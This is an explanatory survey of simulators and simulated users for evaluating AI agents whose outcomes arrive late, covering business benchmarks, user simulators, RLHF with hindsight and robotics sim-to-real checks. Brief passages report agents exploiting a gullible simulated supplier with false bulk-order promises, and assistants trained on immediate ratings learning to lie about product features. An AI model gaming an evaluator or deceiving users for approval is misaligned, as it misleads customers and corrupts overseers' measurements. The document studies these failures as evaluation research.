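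No model did as well as a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The simulated market therefore offered opportunities the models missed, but this result does not show how the models would manage a real company. NovaMind has no real counterpart, so there is no real outcome from which to calculate an error. Even if it had a counterpart, guaranteeing the probability of bankruptcy to within 10 percentage points over 500 daily steps would require an ε of 0.0002.

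### Rule-based programs as a yardstick

Some newer models have beaten a rule-based program in a similar simulator. *CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days, each with its own agent and $500,000 in cash. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The rule-based program lost $47,000 on average, and the other five models lost more. Qwen's gain is uncertain because its average changed sign when the researchers repeated some of the runs.

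GPT-5.6 Sol therefore finished below the rule-based program in CEO-Bench and above the one in CEO Arena. The programs and markets differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither is strong evidence about managers in general. The design of a rule-based program also affects how to interpret a comparison with it. Yan and colleagues chose theirs through a search over 75 simulated worlds with nine companies each, then used it in markets with eight companies and the same number of potential purchases, where competition may have been easier.

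CEO Arena also measures how one agent affects its rivals, which no replay could do because the other companies' agents react. It reran each market with one agent replaced by the rule-based manager. Compared with that manager, Astra earned $116,000 more for its own company, and the seven rivals together earned $350,000 more. Sol earned $132,000 more, but its rivals earned $221,000 less. The rivals' average gain or loss hides large differences, and only four of the 56 effects of one agent on another were reasonably stable across repeated runs.

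The delays in CEO Arena depend on the action. A new price takes effect in the next 7-day decision period, supplies arrive after 5 to 10 days, extra capacity takes 21 to 49 days, and the typical research project takes between 45 and 150 days. Paid market reports arrive after 2 to 14 days. An agent has to make several of these decisions before it has seen the results of its earlier ones.

### Language models as suppliers, and a real shop

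In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business and a language model plays its suppliers. Chen and colleagues criticise this design because the simulated supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might get a low price by promising to buy 10,000 cans a month, then order fifty. A real supplier would ask for a deposit or a contract, or raise the price after the first small order.

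An agent that discovers an error of this kind can exploit it in every negotiation, and its score then includes profits that no real supplier would have allowed. CEO-Bench avoids most such errors by using explicit rules to decide almost every outcome, but its agents can therefore influence the market only in ways that the researchers anticipated.

Vending-Bench is also a better test of long chains of actions than of late outcomes. An agent may have to stay organised for months, but it can correct its prices almost immediately because, as He et al. point out, it sees sales drop the day after it sets a wrong price.

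In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and because it sold some items for less than they had cost. A simulator with undemanding customers would leave out that pressure for discounts and make such an agent look better. Simulated suppliers that the agent can easily persuade, as in the criticism of Vending-Bench, would have the same effect.

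Project Vend covered one shop for one month, and its customers enjoyed testing the agent, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary customers would have exploited the agent. A simulated shop can supply hundreds of comparable months, but researchers still have to check whether its customers bargain as real ones do.

### A marketplace built on real listings

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses real data so that less of the simulator has to be invented. The agent runs a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses abroad. The researchers, who work for Alibaba, took the products, prices, minimum orders and delivery times from real listings on Alibaba.com, and set demand cycles and tariffs to match published sources.

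Each day the agent can use more than 60 tools to research the market, buy stock, change prices, advertise and answer buyers. When it ends the day, buyers choose among all the shops, competitors adjust their offers, and shipments move closer. Holding stock costs money, and any stock left at the end is valued at a discount. An agent that needs official approval to sell in a country must apply early enough or face a fine. Most decisions therefore commit money well before the agent can tell whether they were good.

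The agent never sees true demand, but it can find clues of varying quality. A festival calendar gives clear dates. Google search trends arrive late and need interpretation, and reports of coming market events may be true or false. A careful agent can always find evidence somewhere to tell a strong signal from a rumour.

Across 15 models, average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51 percent of all runs lost money. Only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run. The best strategy written by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. The experts' strategies used only what the agents could see, so this comparison is fairer than one with a program that has access to hidden information. The best expert strategy continually updated its estimates of each product's demand and profit and used them to coordinate prices, advertising and new orders.

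Real listings make the shop's costs realistic because they record suppliers' asking prices, but they do not show how many units a new shop would have sold at $12 instead of $14. Pan and colleagues had to write a rule for how buyers respond to price, and profit depends directly on that rule. They also compared intended behaviour with neglect and misuse to see whether high scores required competent decisions. This comparison is a useful check on the scoring, but it does not test whether a model's simulated profit would match its profit on Alibaba.com.

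### Fitting a simulator to past sales

A log can supply the responses as well as the costs. LinkedIn needed a rule for assigning potential business customers to one of three sales channels. Results from the online channel arrived within tens of days, but results from personal contact with a sales representative could take a few months to a year. A randomised trial would have been slow and costly.

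*Sales Channel Optimization via Simulations Based on Observational Data with Delayed Rewards* (2022) describes a simulator that LinkedIn fitted to data on more than 200,000 potential customers. The researchers grouped similar customers and calculated each group's past success rate in each channel. When a policy assigns a simulated customer to a channel, the simulator randomly draws success or failure using the group's success rate for that channel. It then draws a delay from the recorded delays for the same channel and result, and reveals the result only after that delay.

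LinUCB, an algorithm that keeps learning and gives extra weight to choices it is unsure about, won 18 to 47 percent more customers than LinkedIn's existing rule, depending on the assumptions. The gain was 19 to 26 percent with success rates taken from the log, and 34 to 47 percent when the researchers replaced those rates with random ones from a similar range. A conventional prediction model gained −1 to 7 percent with the logged rates and 20 to 32 percent with the random ones.

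LinUCB performed best under both sets of assumptions, which is a reason to try it. The size of its advantage is much less certain, since all these gains occurred inside the simulator. The recorded success rates may also be wrong for customers the old rule would never have sent to a given channel. LinkedIn had assigned channels using a few customer characteristics, so if the sales representatives mostly received promising customers, the simulator would overestimate their channel's success rate.

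### Twelve weeks of data, 36 weeks of simulation

The LinkedIn simulator treats each customer as a single decision. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, needed a simulator in which each decision affects the next. They are preparing a trial of an app that sends activity suggestions to heart patients for 36 weeks. An agent decides twice a day, six days a week, whether to send one. The outcome is a weekly score, from 1 to 7, for how patients feel about being active. A suggestion may improve the score, but too many may annoy patients, who then use the app less and benefit less later on.

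The data came from an earlier 12-week trial in which each suggestion was sent at random with probability one half, so the hidden causes that can distort a log did not influence the decisions. Of the 43 people who had finished, the researchers excluded eight with too little data and seven whose scores were already near the top. They fitted a separate model to each of the remaining 28, although parts of each model also used information from the other participants.

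To check the models, Liu and colleagues simulated weeks 2 to 12 a hundred times for each participant, using the suggestions that person had actually received. The middle 95 percent of the simulated values contained 92.7 percent of the real weekly scores and 89.9 percent of the real step counts after each decision.

These figures are close to 95 percent, but the test was easy because it checked the models against the same weeks of data used to fit them. Fitting them to the first eight weeks and predicting the last four would have been harder. Wide intervals are also more likely to include the real values.

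The planned trial is three times as long and has 432 decisions per participant, far too many for the Hε bound to be useful. Support for weeks 13 to 36 comes from three other sources.

One is a requirement that errors fade. The researchers calculated g, the fraction from the earlier formula, as a measure of how strongly each participant's state in one week affects the next, both directly and through behaviour such as app use. They required its absolute value to be below 1 under the most extreme patterns of suggestions, and they penalised models that came close to 1. This keeps the simulation stable, but the researchers imposed the condition on the models rather than observing it in people. If each missed week makes another more likely, until a person gives up altogether, a model that meets this condition can't reproduce that collapse.

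The program also clips continuous values to the range seen in the earlier trial. This prevents absurd values, but it also prevents simulated participants from becoming more active than anyone was in the first 12 weeks. The researchers ran 8,400 simulations of 36 weeks, in which the agent always, never or randomly sent suggestions. Every simulation finished with finite values, though some participants' values still clustered at the limits.

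The third source is an expert diagram of causes and effects, which determines what can influence what. Where data were scarce, the researchers adjusted some effects in the direction they expected, for example by assuming in advance that a recent run of many suggestions slightly reduces activity. These assumptions are reasonable, but no measurement from after the third month tests them. The model of the score includes the number of weeks in the study, so any trend it projects after week 12 is an extrapolation.

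The researchers used the simulator to choose between five versions of a learning agent. They compared the versions in the fitted simulator and in two altered ones, where suggestions had weaker or stronger effects. Versions that gave little weight to anything more than two weeks away did worse in all three. Only one version beat sending suggestions at random, by a small margin in the weaker-effect and fitted simulators and by a clear margin in the stronger-effect one. A choice that holds across all three simulators is safer than one based on a single simulator, though all three share the same diagram. The new trial, due to start in autumn 2026, should provide the missing weeks of data.

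### Late consequences and late feedback

A simulator can delay a consequence or only the agent's feedback about it. A consequence is late when, for example, a customer resents a discount only once it ends, and the simulator has to model that delayed reaction accurately. Only the feedback is late when a customer logs in today but the login appears in the company's records tomorrow. This kind of delay affects the outcome only if the agent would have acted differently with earlier information.

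*GCAM-GYM* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a climate-policy benchmark that has both kinds of delay and can change one without the other. An agent sets a worldwide carbon price for each of seven five-year periods, and GCAM, an established model of energy, land, water, climate and the economy, calculates the results up to 2060. The price in 2030 can affect the temperature in 2060 through decades of investment and emissions. In a separate test, the researchers withheld each period's results from the agent for one further period, without changing how the simulated climate worked.

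The extra feedback delay barely changed the scores, but the researchers say that the comparison does not identify the effect of delay. The best method scored −0.708 in both tests, and an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored −1.045 without the extra delay and −1.021 with it (higher is better). Five of the seven methods choose all seven prices before an episode starts, and another always sets the price at zero, so a delay during the episode could not affect them. Only the GPT-5.6 Sol agent could have reacted to the delay, and it had just three attempts in each of ten runs.

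The LinkedIn simulator also delays only the feedback, because the program sets each result when the policy picks a channel. LinUCB gained 24 to 30 percent over the old rule without delays and 23 to 33 percent with the usual delays. An evaluator would learn little from either test about how an agent copes with late consequences. Testing that requires a rule like the one for expiring discounts, where an action that helps now does harm later.

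GCAM-Gym also shows that a programming error can make a simulator's results wrong even when it is based on a respected model. About 22 percent of its 3,210 attempted runs failed, almost all for numerical reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the program's checks was changing the state it was supposed to inspect. Leaving out that check changed the recorded 2060 temperature for one policy from −0.66°C to 1.96°C, though they had not validated the second figure either.

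Both temperatures are below the benchmark's 2°C target, so this policy would have passed either way. But some impossibly cold results had entered the set of best trade-offs between cost and temperature. The search methods had used these faulty results to decide which policies to try next, so the researchers would have to rerun the searches from the start to repair the comparison, rather than just recalculate the final scores.

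## Simulated people in place of real users

Evaluators of conversational agents usually have a language model play the customer. They can use written rules to determine whether a simulated customer renews, but not to generate her reply to an agent's email.

### How a language model plays a customer

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the agent can look up and change orders in a shop's database. A second language model plays the customer from a short brief that the agent never sees. One brief that Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, adapted for their experiments contains:

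- a goal, which is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home;
- facts the agent may need, such as an order number and a postcode;
- a fallback, which is to exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard.

The customer model writes a message, and the agent replies or changes an order. The customer model then writes its next message from the brief and the conversation so far. The exchange continues until the customer model signals that it has finished. The program then checks whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

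*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulated users from records of real people. Each recorded session yields a profile of the person's goal, requirements, preferences, writing style and reasons for stopping. The simulated session opens with the person's real first message, and a model writes every later user message. The model can see the text files the agent has produced and is instructed to base its approval on such evidence. The session ends when the model stops or after 30 user messages.

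A simulated subscriber's profile could include the most she will pay and two bad experiences with the support team. The program would move the date forward between the ten contacts and prompt the model on day 90 to decide whether she renews. Return visits, complaints and regret also depend on how the simulated person reacts to earlier events. If she forgives a broken promise that a real customer would have remembered, the error can grow with each later contact.

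### Real people on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people, but the researchers attribute the lower success rate to those models' difficulty following complex briefs.

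The simulated customers made the tasks easier by being clear and cooperative. About 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three. People also used more accusatory language, and models more often suggested alternatives.

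The researchers combined such comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, which cover communication style, the information customers give, how they clarify things, how they react to problems, how often the agent succeeds, and how they rate it. The first four scores compare the rate of each behaviour in the model, M, with the rate in people, H:

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

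GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, so GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while comparing groups of people with one another gave 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

Participants also rated the agent after each conversation, and the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using it again, but 0.15 points lower on whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers nonetheless describe simulated feedback as uniformly more positive. The question about using the agent again is the study's closest measure of a late outcome, but people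 answered it right after the conversation and never had to act on their answer.

People's ratings also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. In 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the benchmark, since later audits found some. But a customer can also be satisfied at the time of the survey because she doesn't yet know that the wrong item is on its way, and she would only complain a week later.

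Telling a model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

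The participants were also playing a role, and none of them was waiting for a real refund. The researchers kept only conversations that a language model judged well acted, which may have removed some genuine confusion along with careless work. Real customers could therefore differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did.

### Differences between groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues used only 18 retail tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o, but recruited a wider range of people. Eight of their nine groups had about 40 participants each, and one had 22. Six groups were Americans, divided by age and by whether they spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks.

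The researchers first had several models play the customer in all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks, without human participants. The same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A company that updated its simulator between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

The human study used three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by the agent's success rate over five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded with 39.0 percent of American participants. The simulation therefore understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones.

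Chance may explain part of the first error. An agent with a 30.8 percent chance of completing a task will still fail five runs in a row about 16 percent of the time, making the task look impossible. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because of such failures, so fresh simulated runs would probably have gone better. Chance doesn't explain the error on moderate tasks, because the simulated average over all retail tasks was 67.8 percent, even higher than 60. But each level contained only three tasks, so neither figure is precise.

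The comparison between groups is more reliable because all groups drew on the same tasks and the researchers compared them with the same simulated results. The simulated success rate averaged 50 percent by design. The real rate was 50.6 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real rates across the six levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

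The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points. However, all the participants in the first group were White and all in the second were Black, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

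Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the simulated ones but only 24.5 percent of those with people, where the customer was more often at fault. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would see too few of the misunderstandings that an agent could prevent by asking better questions.

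When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of participants from India and Kenya and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its results moved further from those of Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. A company with varied customers may therefore need several simulators, each checked against the people it represents.

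### Predicting the next click and reproducing a whole visit

Researchers can compare simulated behaviour with the records that returning customers leave at a shop. *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark with 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian online marketplace. A simulator receives the shopper's profile, earlier actions and current page, then chooses one of 13 types of action, such as scrolling, opening a product or leaving.

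UserArena tests simulators in two ways. In a replay, the simulator predicts the next action from a recorded page, then moves to the next recorded page even if the prediction was wrong. In a rollout, the simulator's own actions determine which page it sees next.

A simulator can be better at predicting single actions and still be worse at simulating whole visits. Suppose real shoppers scroll 90 percent of the time and otherwise leave. A simulator that always scrolls predicts 90 percent of actions correctly, but its visits never end. One that leaves at random 10 percent of the time predicts only 82 percent correctly, but its visits have the right average length.

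The table shows four of the nine simulators that the researchers compared, all built on the same small language model. Accuracy is an average over action types other than scrolling. The last column compares how simulated and real sessions end: with a purchase, with something in the cart, with browsing only, or at the program's limit. Its values run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

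| Simulator | Correct next actions in replay | Error in average session length in rollout | Mismatch in how sessions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32% | 1.7 actions | 0.04 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 2.9 actions | 0.28 |
| STA | 29% | 1.8 actions | 0.15 |
| SimUSER | 17% | 9.3 actions | 0.07 |

Customer-R1 was nearly twice as accurate as SimUSER on single actions, but SimUSER was much closer to the real mix of session endings. SimUSER's sessions were still unrealistic, with an average length that was off by more than nine actions. A simulator can therefore produce about the right number of purchases through unrealistic sessions.

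OPTD, the researchers' own method, did best on all eight measures of behaviour in single sessions. It trains a simulator on its own responses, guided by a teacher model that also sees a summary of what the shopper wanted during the whole visit. OPTD also did well on records covering about ten visits per shopper, where its mismatch in endings fell below 0.01. But none of the measures tests whether or when a shopper comes back, so even this result doesn't show that a simulator can predict return visits.

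Zhao and colleagues also compared eight simulators with a real experiment in which the marketplace tried two ways of ranking products. They showed each ranking to 5,000 simulated users and measured the difference in clicks per page view. For every 1.00 point of real difference, OPTD predicted 0.71 and Customer-R1 predicted 0.19. Two much larger general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated the difference, predicting 1.58 and 2.15.

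In ordinary rollouts, Customer-R1's click rate was off by only about two clicks per 100 actions on the product feed. It reproduced normal behaviour fairly well but barely responded when the ranking changed, and an evaluator needs to measure that response. This was one experiment on clicks, and the paper gives no margins of error. The experiment doesn't show how well any simulator would predict a new agent's effect on renewals.

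### Three levels of fidelity

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed judging simulators at three levels. Their tasks are longer, such as building a web app or designing a logo, and users inspect the agent's work and ask for changes.

The first level is whether the simulator ranks agents as real users do. A language model labels the user's reactions, and each agent's satisfaction score is

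(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions.

The second level compares simulated and real users as populations, looking at what they ask for, how long their messages and sessions are, how they react after an agent's error, and how much of the information they provide. The third level compares each simulated session with the person it represents to check that the goal, requirements and character match.

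The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the scores at the three levels.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Single sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
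| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena matched real users' ranking of agents best, though it was not the most lifelike simulator at either of the other levels. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real one, which corresponds to ordering 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents correctly. Sonnet 5's correlation of 0.44 corresponds to 26 correct pairs. A company choosing between two similar agents could easily pick the worse one with either simulator.

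A simulator can hide a difference between agents. In one example, a simulated user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a video channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". A real customer might accept the second package at first and complain when she tries to use it.

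To test whether their measures could detect such failures, the researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users. For example, they changed a user's goal, removed requirements, ended sessions early, told the user to approve broken work, or made the user favour one agent. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure reliably fell. Measures adapted from three earlier studies detected five or six faults, and the new set detected all ten. Only the new set detected favouritism towards one agent, which lowered ranking agreement by 0.04.

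The same researchers chose the faults, which somewhat favours the new measures. Detecting a fault on average is also easier than identifying individual bad sessions. When the researchers set a threshold that let through 5 percent of sessions with faults in goals, requirements or character, the best measure kept only 10 percent of the undamaged ones, so filtering with it would discard most of the good data.

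A fault can make a simulator look more realistic. Without faults, the simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so ending their sessions early brought the average length closer to the real one. None of the population measures detected this fault, but the check on individual users' requirements did. The population measures also missed another fault, approval of broken work, when it affected half the sessions, and detected it only when it affected all of them.

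### Rating advice after its consequences

Even a realistic simulated user may approve bad advice if she rates it before seeing its consequences. Developers often train assistants on such immediate ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated consequence of the advice before rating it.

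Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. The researchers score buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scores 1.

If the assistant falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, a customer who is 90 percent sure this is true expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so she rates the lie higher if she rates immediately. If she first sees a simulated delivery of a television without 8K, the purchase is worth −1 and she rates the honest answer higher.

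Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger Llama model played the customers, simulated the consequences of their decisions and gave the ratings. In the main shopping test, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their decisions to below zero. Training on ratings given after the simulated consequences raised both.

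The researchers then tested two versions of the shopping assistant on 200 people. Participants rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could then return the product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
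| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two assistants were almost the same, but the ratings differed clearly once people knew the outcome. This is good evidence for delaying judgement when the outcome is easy to establish, as it was in this study because the researchers had decided in advance which features each product had.

The simulated consequence must also not depend on what the assistant claims. If the simulator treated the false claim about 8K as true and simulated the delivery of an 8K television, it would reward the lie again. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt that generates the state of the world. They argue that this removes the assistant's incentive to distort its advice, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

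But a simulator's mistakes can still lead evaluators to reward bad decisions. If the subscription company's simulator left out customers' annoyance when a discount ends, evaluators judging in hindsight would approve too many discounts. The researchers acknowledge that consequences that unfold in several stages may need simulations that adapt to the situation.

### The case for simulated users

The main advantage of simulated users is that evaluators can run many more tests. Seshadri and colleagues expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, testing nine agents on 165 tasks with three people per task would take participants about 700 hours. Simulated users can also start from the same profile with each new agent, whereas a person would remember the previous conversation.

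An evaluation can still rank agents correctly when its simulated users make tasks too easy, unless they help some agents more than others. For example, an agent that is bad at asking questions benefits most from simulated customers who volunteer all the details, so it may look as good as one that copes well with real customers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Evaluators should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. For the renewal agent, a short test with people could show whether simulated customers write and react realistically during a contact. The company would still need real renewals to check the simulated customers' decisions on day 90.

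## Checking and correcting replays and simulators with real outcomes

Evaluators can learn how far to trust a replay or simulator by comparing its past scores with real outcomes that have since arrived. They can also use a small number of real outcomes to correct a new score.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test is whether a simulator reproduces the results of the agent that made the log. A simulator that fails is clearly wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that it is right. For example, the simulator fitted to the discount log without data on which customers were wavering would match the old agent's overall renewal rate of 68 percent exactly and still rank the wrong policy higher.

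A harder test is to predict a past agent's results without using its log to build the simulator. Suppose the company has used five agents. The evaluator fits the simulator to four agents' logs, predicts the fifth agent's renewal rate, and repeats this until each agent has been left out once. If the errors are −4, +2, +6, −1 and +3 points, their typical size (the root mean square) is 3.6 points. This figure is a better guide to the simulator's error for a new agent than the sampling error, which the evaluator can shrink at will by simulating more customers. It is a fair guide only if the new agent differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.

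Another test of a simulator is whether it ranks several agents in the same order as their real outcomes do. A random ranking of three agents is right one time in six, so the test needs more than three. The agents should also be close in quality, because almost any simulator will rank a good agent above a broken one.

The strongest test is to forecast a new agent's result before anyone knows it. The evaluator freezes the agent and the simulator version, records the predicted renewal rate, and waits 90 days for the actual rate. This prevents anyone from adjusting the simulator to match the outcome. OpenAI's blind forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour were a test of this kind, but they covered behaviour visible in single replies.

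The order of these tests is only a rough guide. A correct ranking of ten varied agents may be better evidence than one good forecast for an agent that hardly differs from its predecessor.

### Right order, wrong level

A simulator can rank agents correctly while getting every renewal rate wrong, or rank them incorrectly while getting every rate nearly right. Suppose the company has tested three agents both in real use and in two simulators.

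| Agent | Real renewal rate | Optimistic simulator | Close simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| B | 54% | 69% | 56% |
| C | 58% | 73% | 55% |

The optimistic simulator overestimates every agent's renewal rate by 15 points but ranks the agents correctly. The close simulator is never off by more than four points, but it ranks B first, and choosing B over C would lose the company four renewals per hundred customers. If an agent needs a renewal rate of 60 percent to pay for itself, though, the company would approve all three agents using the optimistic simulator and correctly reject them using the close one.

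Many studies report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The optimistic simulator has a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not show that simulated scores match real ones. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, accounts for the size of the real differences between misordered agents. For each agent, the evaluator finds the largest real difference between it and any agent that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, counting 0 if there is none, and then averages these values across agents. The optimistic simulator scores 0. The close one reverses B and C, whose real scores differ by four points, so it scores (0 + 4 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7 points.

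Robotics offers many checks of this kind because a robot's attempt at a task, such as picking up a cup, is soon over. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator ranked three kinds of robot policy correctly on both tasks, although its success rates were too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on the real robot, but the two sets of scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks. That test was relatively easy because the starting positions came from the range used to train the simulator.

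A simulator that accurately estimates one policy's success rate may still misjudge another's. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and its simulator ranked them correctly in eight. In the ninth, the first policy's success rate was 40 percent in reality and 37.5 percent in simulation, while the second's was 35 percent in reality and 73.75 percent in simulation. An evaluator who had checked only the first policy would have found an error of 2.5 points and trusted the simulator.

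Too few trials can also make a ranking unreliable, even in a good simulator. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared simulated results for eight policies with a real-world leaderboard and found that the correlation improved with more trials.

### Three simulators and the same real trials

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested three simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, against the same real trials. The researchers compared five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements, on matched simulated and real versions of nine tabletop tasks. They varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects. They made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

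The table gives the rank correlation between each simulator's order of the five models and the real order, where 1 means the same order.

| What the researchers changed | Best model in reality | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | GR00T N1.7 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | π0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Instructions | π0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Objects | π0.5 | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |
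| Average | | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |

REALM did best on average, but no simulator was best under all four kinds of change. VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking of the models exactly when the instructions changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance changed. REALM and VLA-Arena were equally useful for a company that only wants the best model, because both ranked π0.5 first under every kind of change, which was correct for three of the four.

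These differences are uncertain. A random order of five models reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Each real success rate came from about 45 runs, so the measured rates of two equally good models could easily differ by ten points. The researchers say their results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

They also checked whether the same changes lowered success in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered success most, followed by changes of layout. REALM showed the same pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes of layout lowered success most. This check is also useful for simulated customers, since the human comparison studies found that conversations with simulated and real customers failed for different reasons.

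*SimFoundry* (2026) also shows how much the choice of simulator matters. For the same real policies, results in its simulator had an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 with real results, more than 0.59 higher than for a rival simulator, PolaRiS. SimFoundry's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they note that PolaRiS does better if evaluators first train the policies briefly on PolaRiS data. A company should still check the simulator it plans to use, because good results from a different simulator are little evidence that its own is accurate.

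### Teaching policies tried on real pupils

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warned that simulated students can make a new way of teaching look better than it is. Working with a computer tutor for fractions, they used the records of more than 1,000 pupils to model how pupils learn, then used the model to design an adaptive policy for ordering exercises. The policy looked better in simulation, but in an experiment with more than 300 pupils, none of the five policies tested led to significantly better results.

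The researchers had used the same model to design and judge the policy. For example, a model that wrongly assumes pupils never forget will favour a policy without revision and then score it highly.

The robust evaluation matrix addresses this by testing each policy in several models. Each row is a policy, each column is a model of learning with different assumptions, and each cell holds the simulated test result. Suppose a new policy beats the old one by two points in the model that produced it, but loses by half a point in two others. The losses suggest that its advantage may depend on the first model's assumptions. Doroudi and colleagues showed that the matrix could have given them reason to doubt the fractions policy, and that they could also use it to identify a policy that does help.

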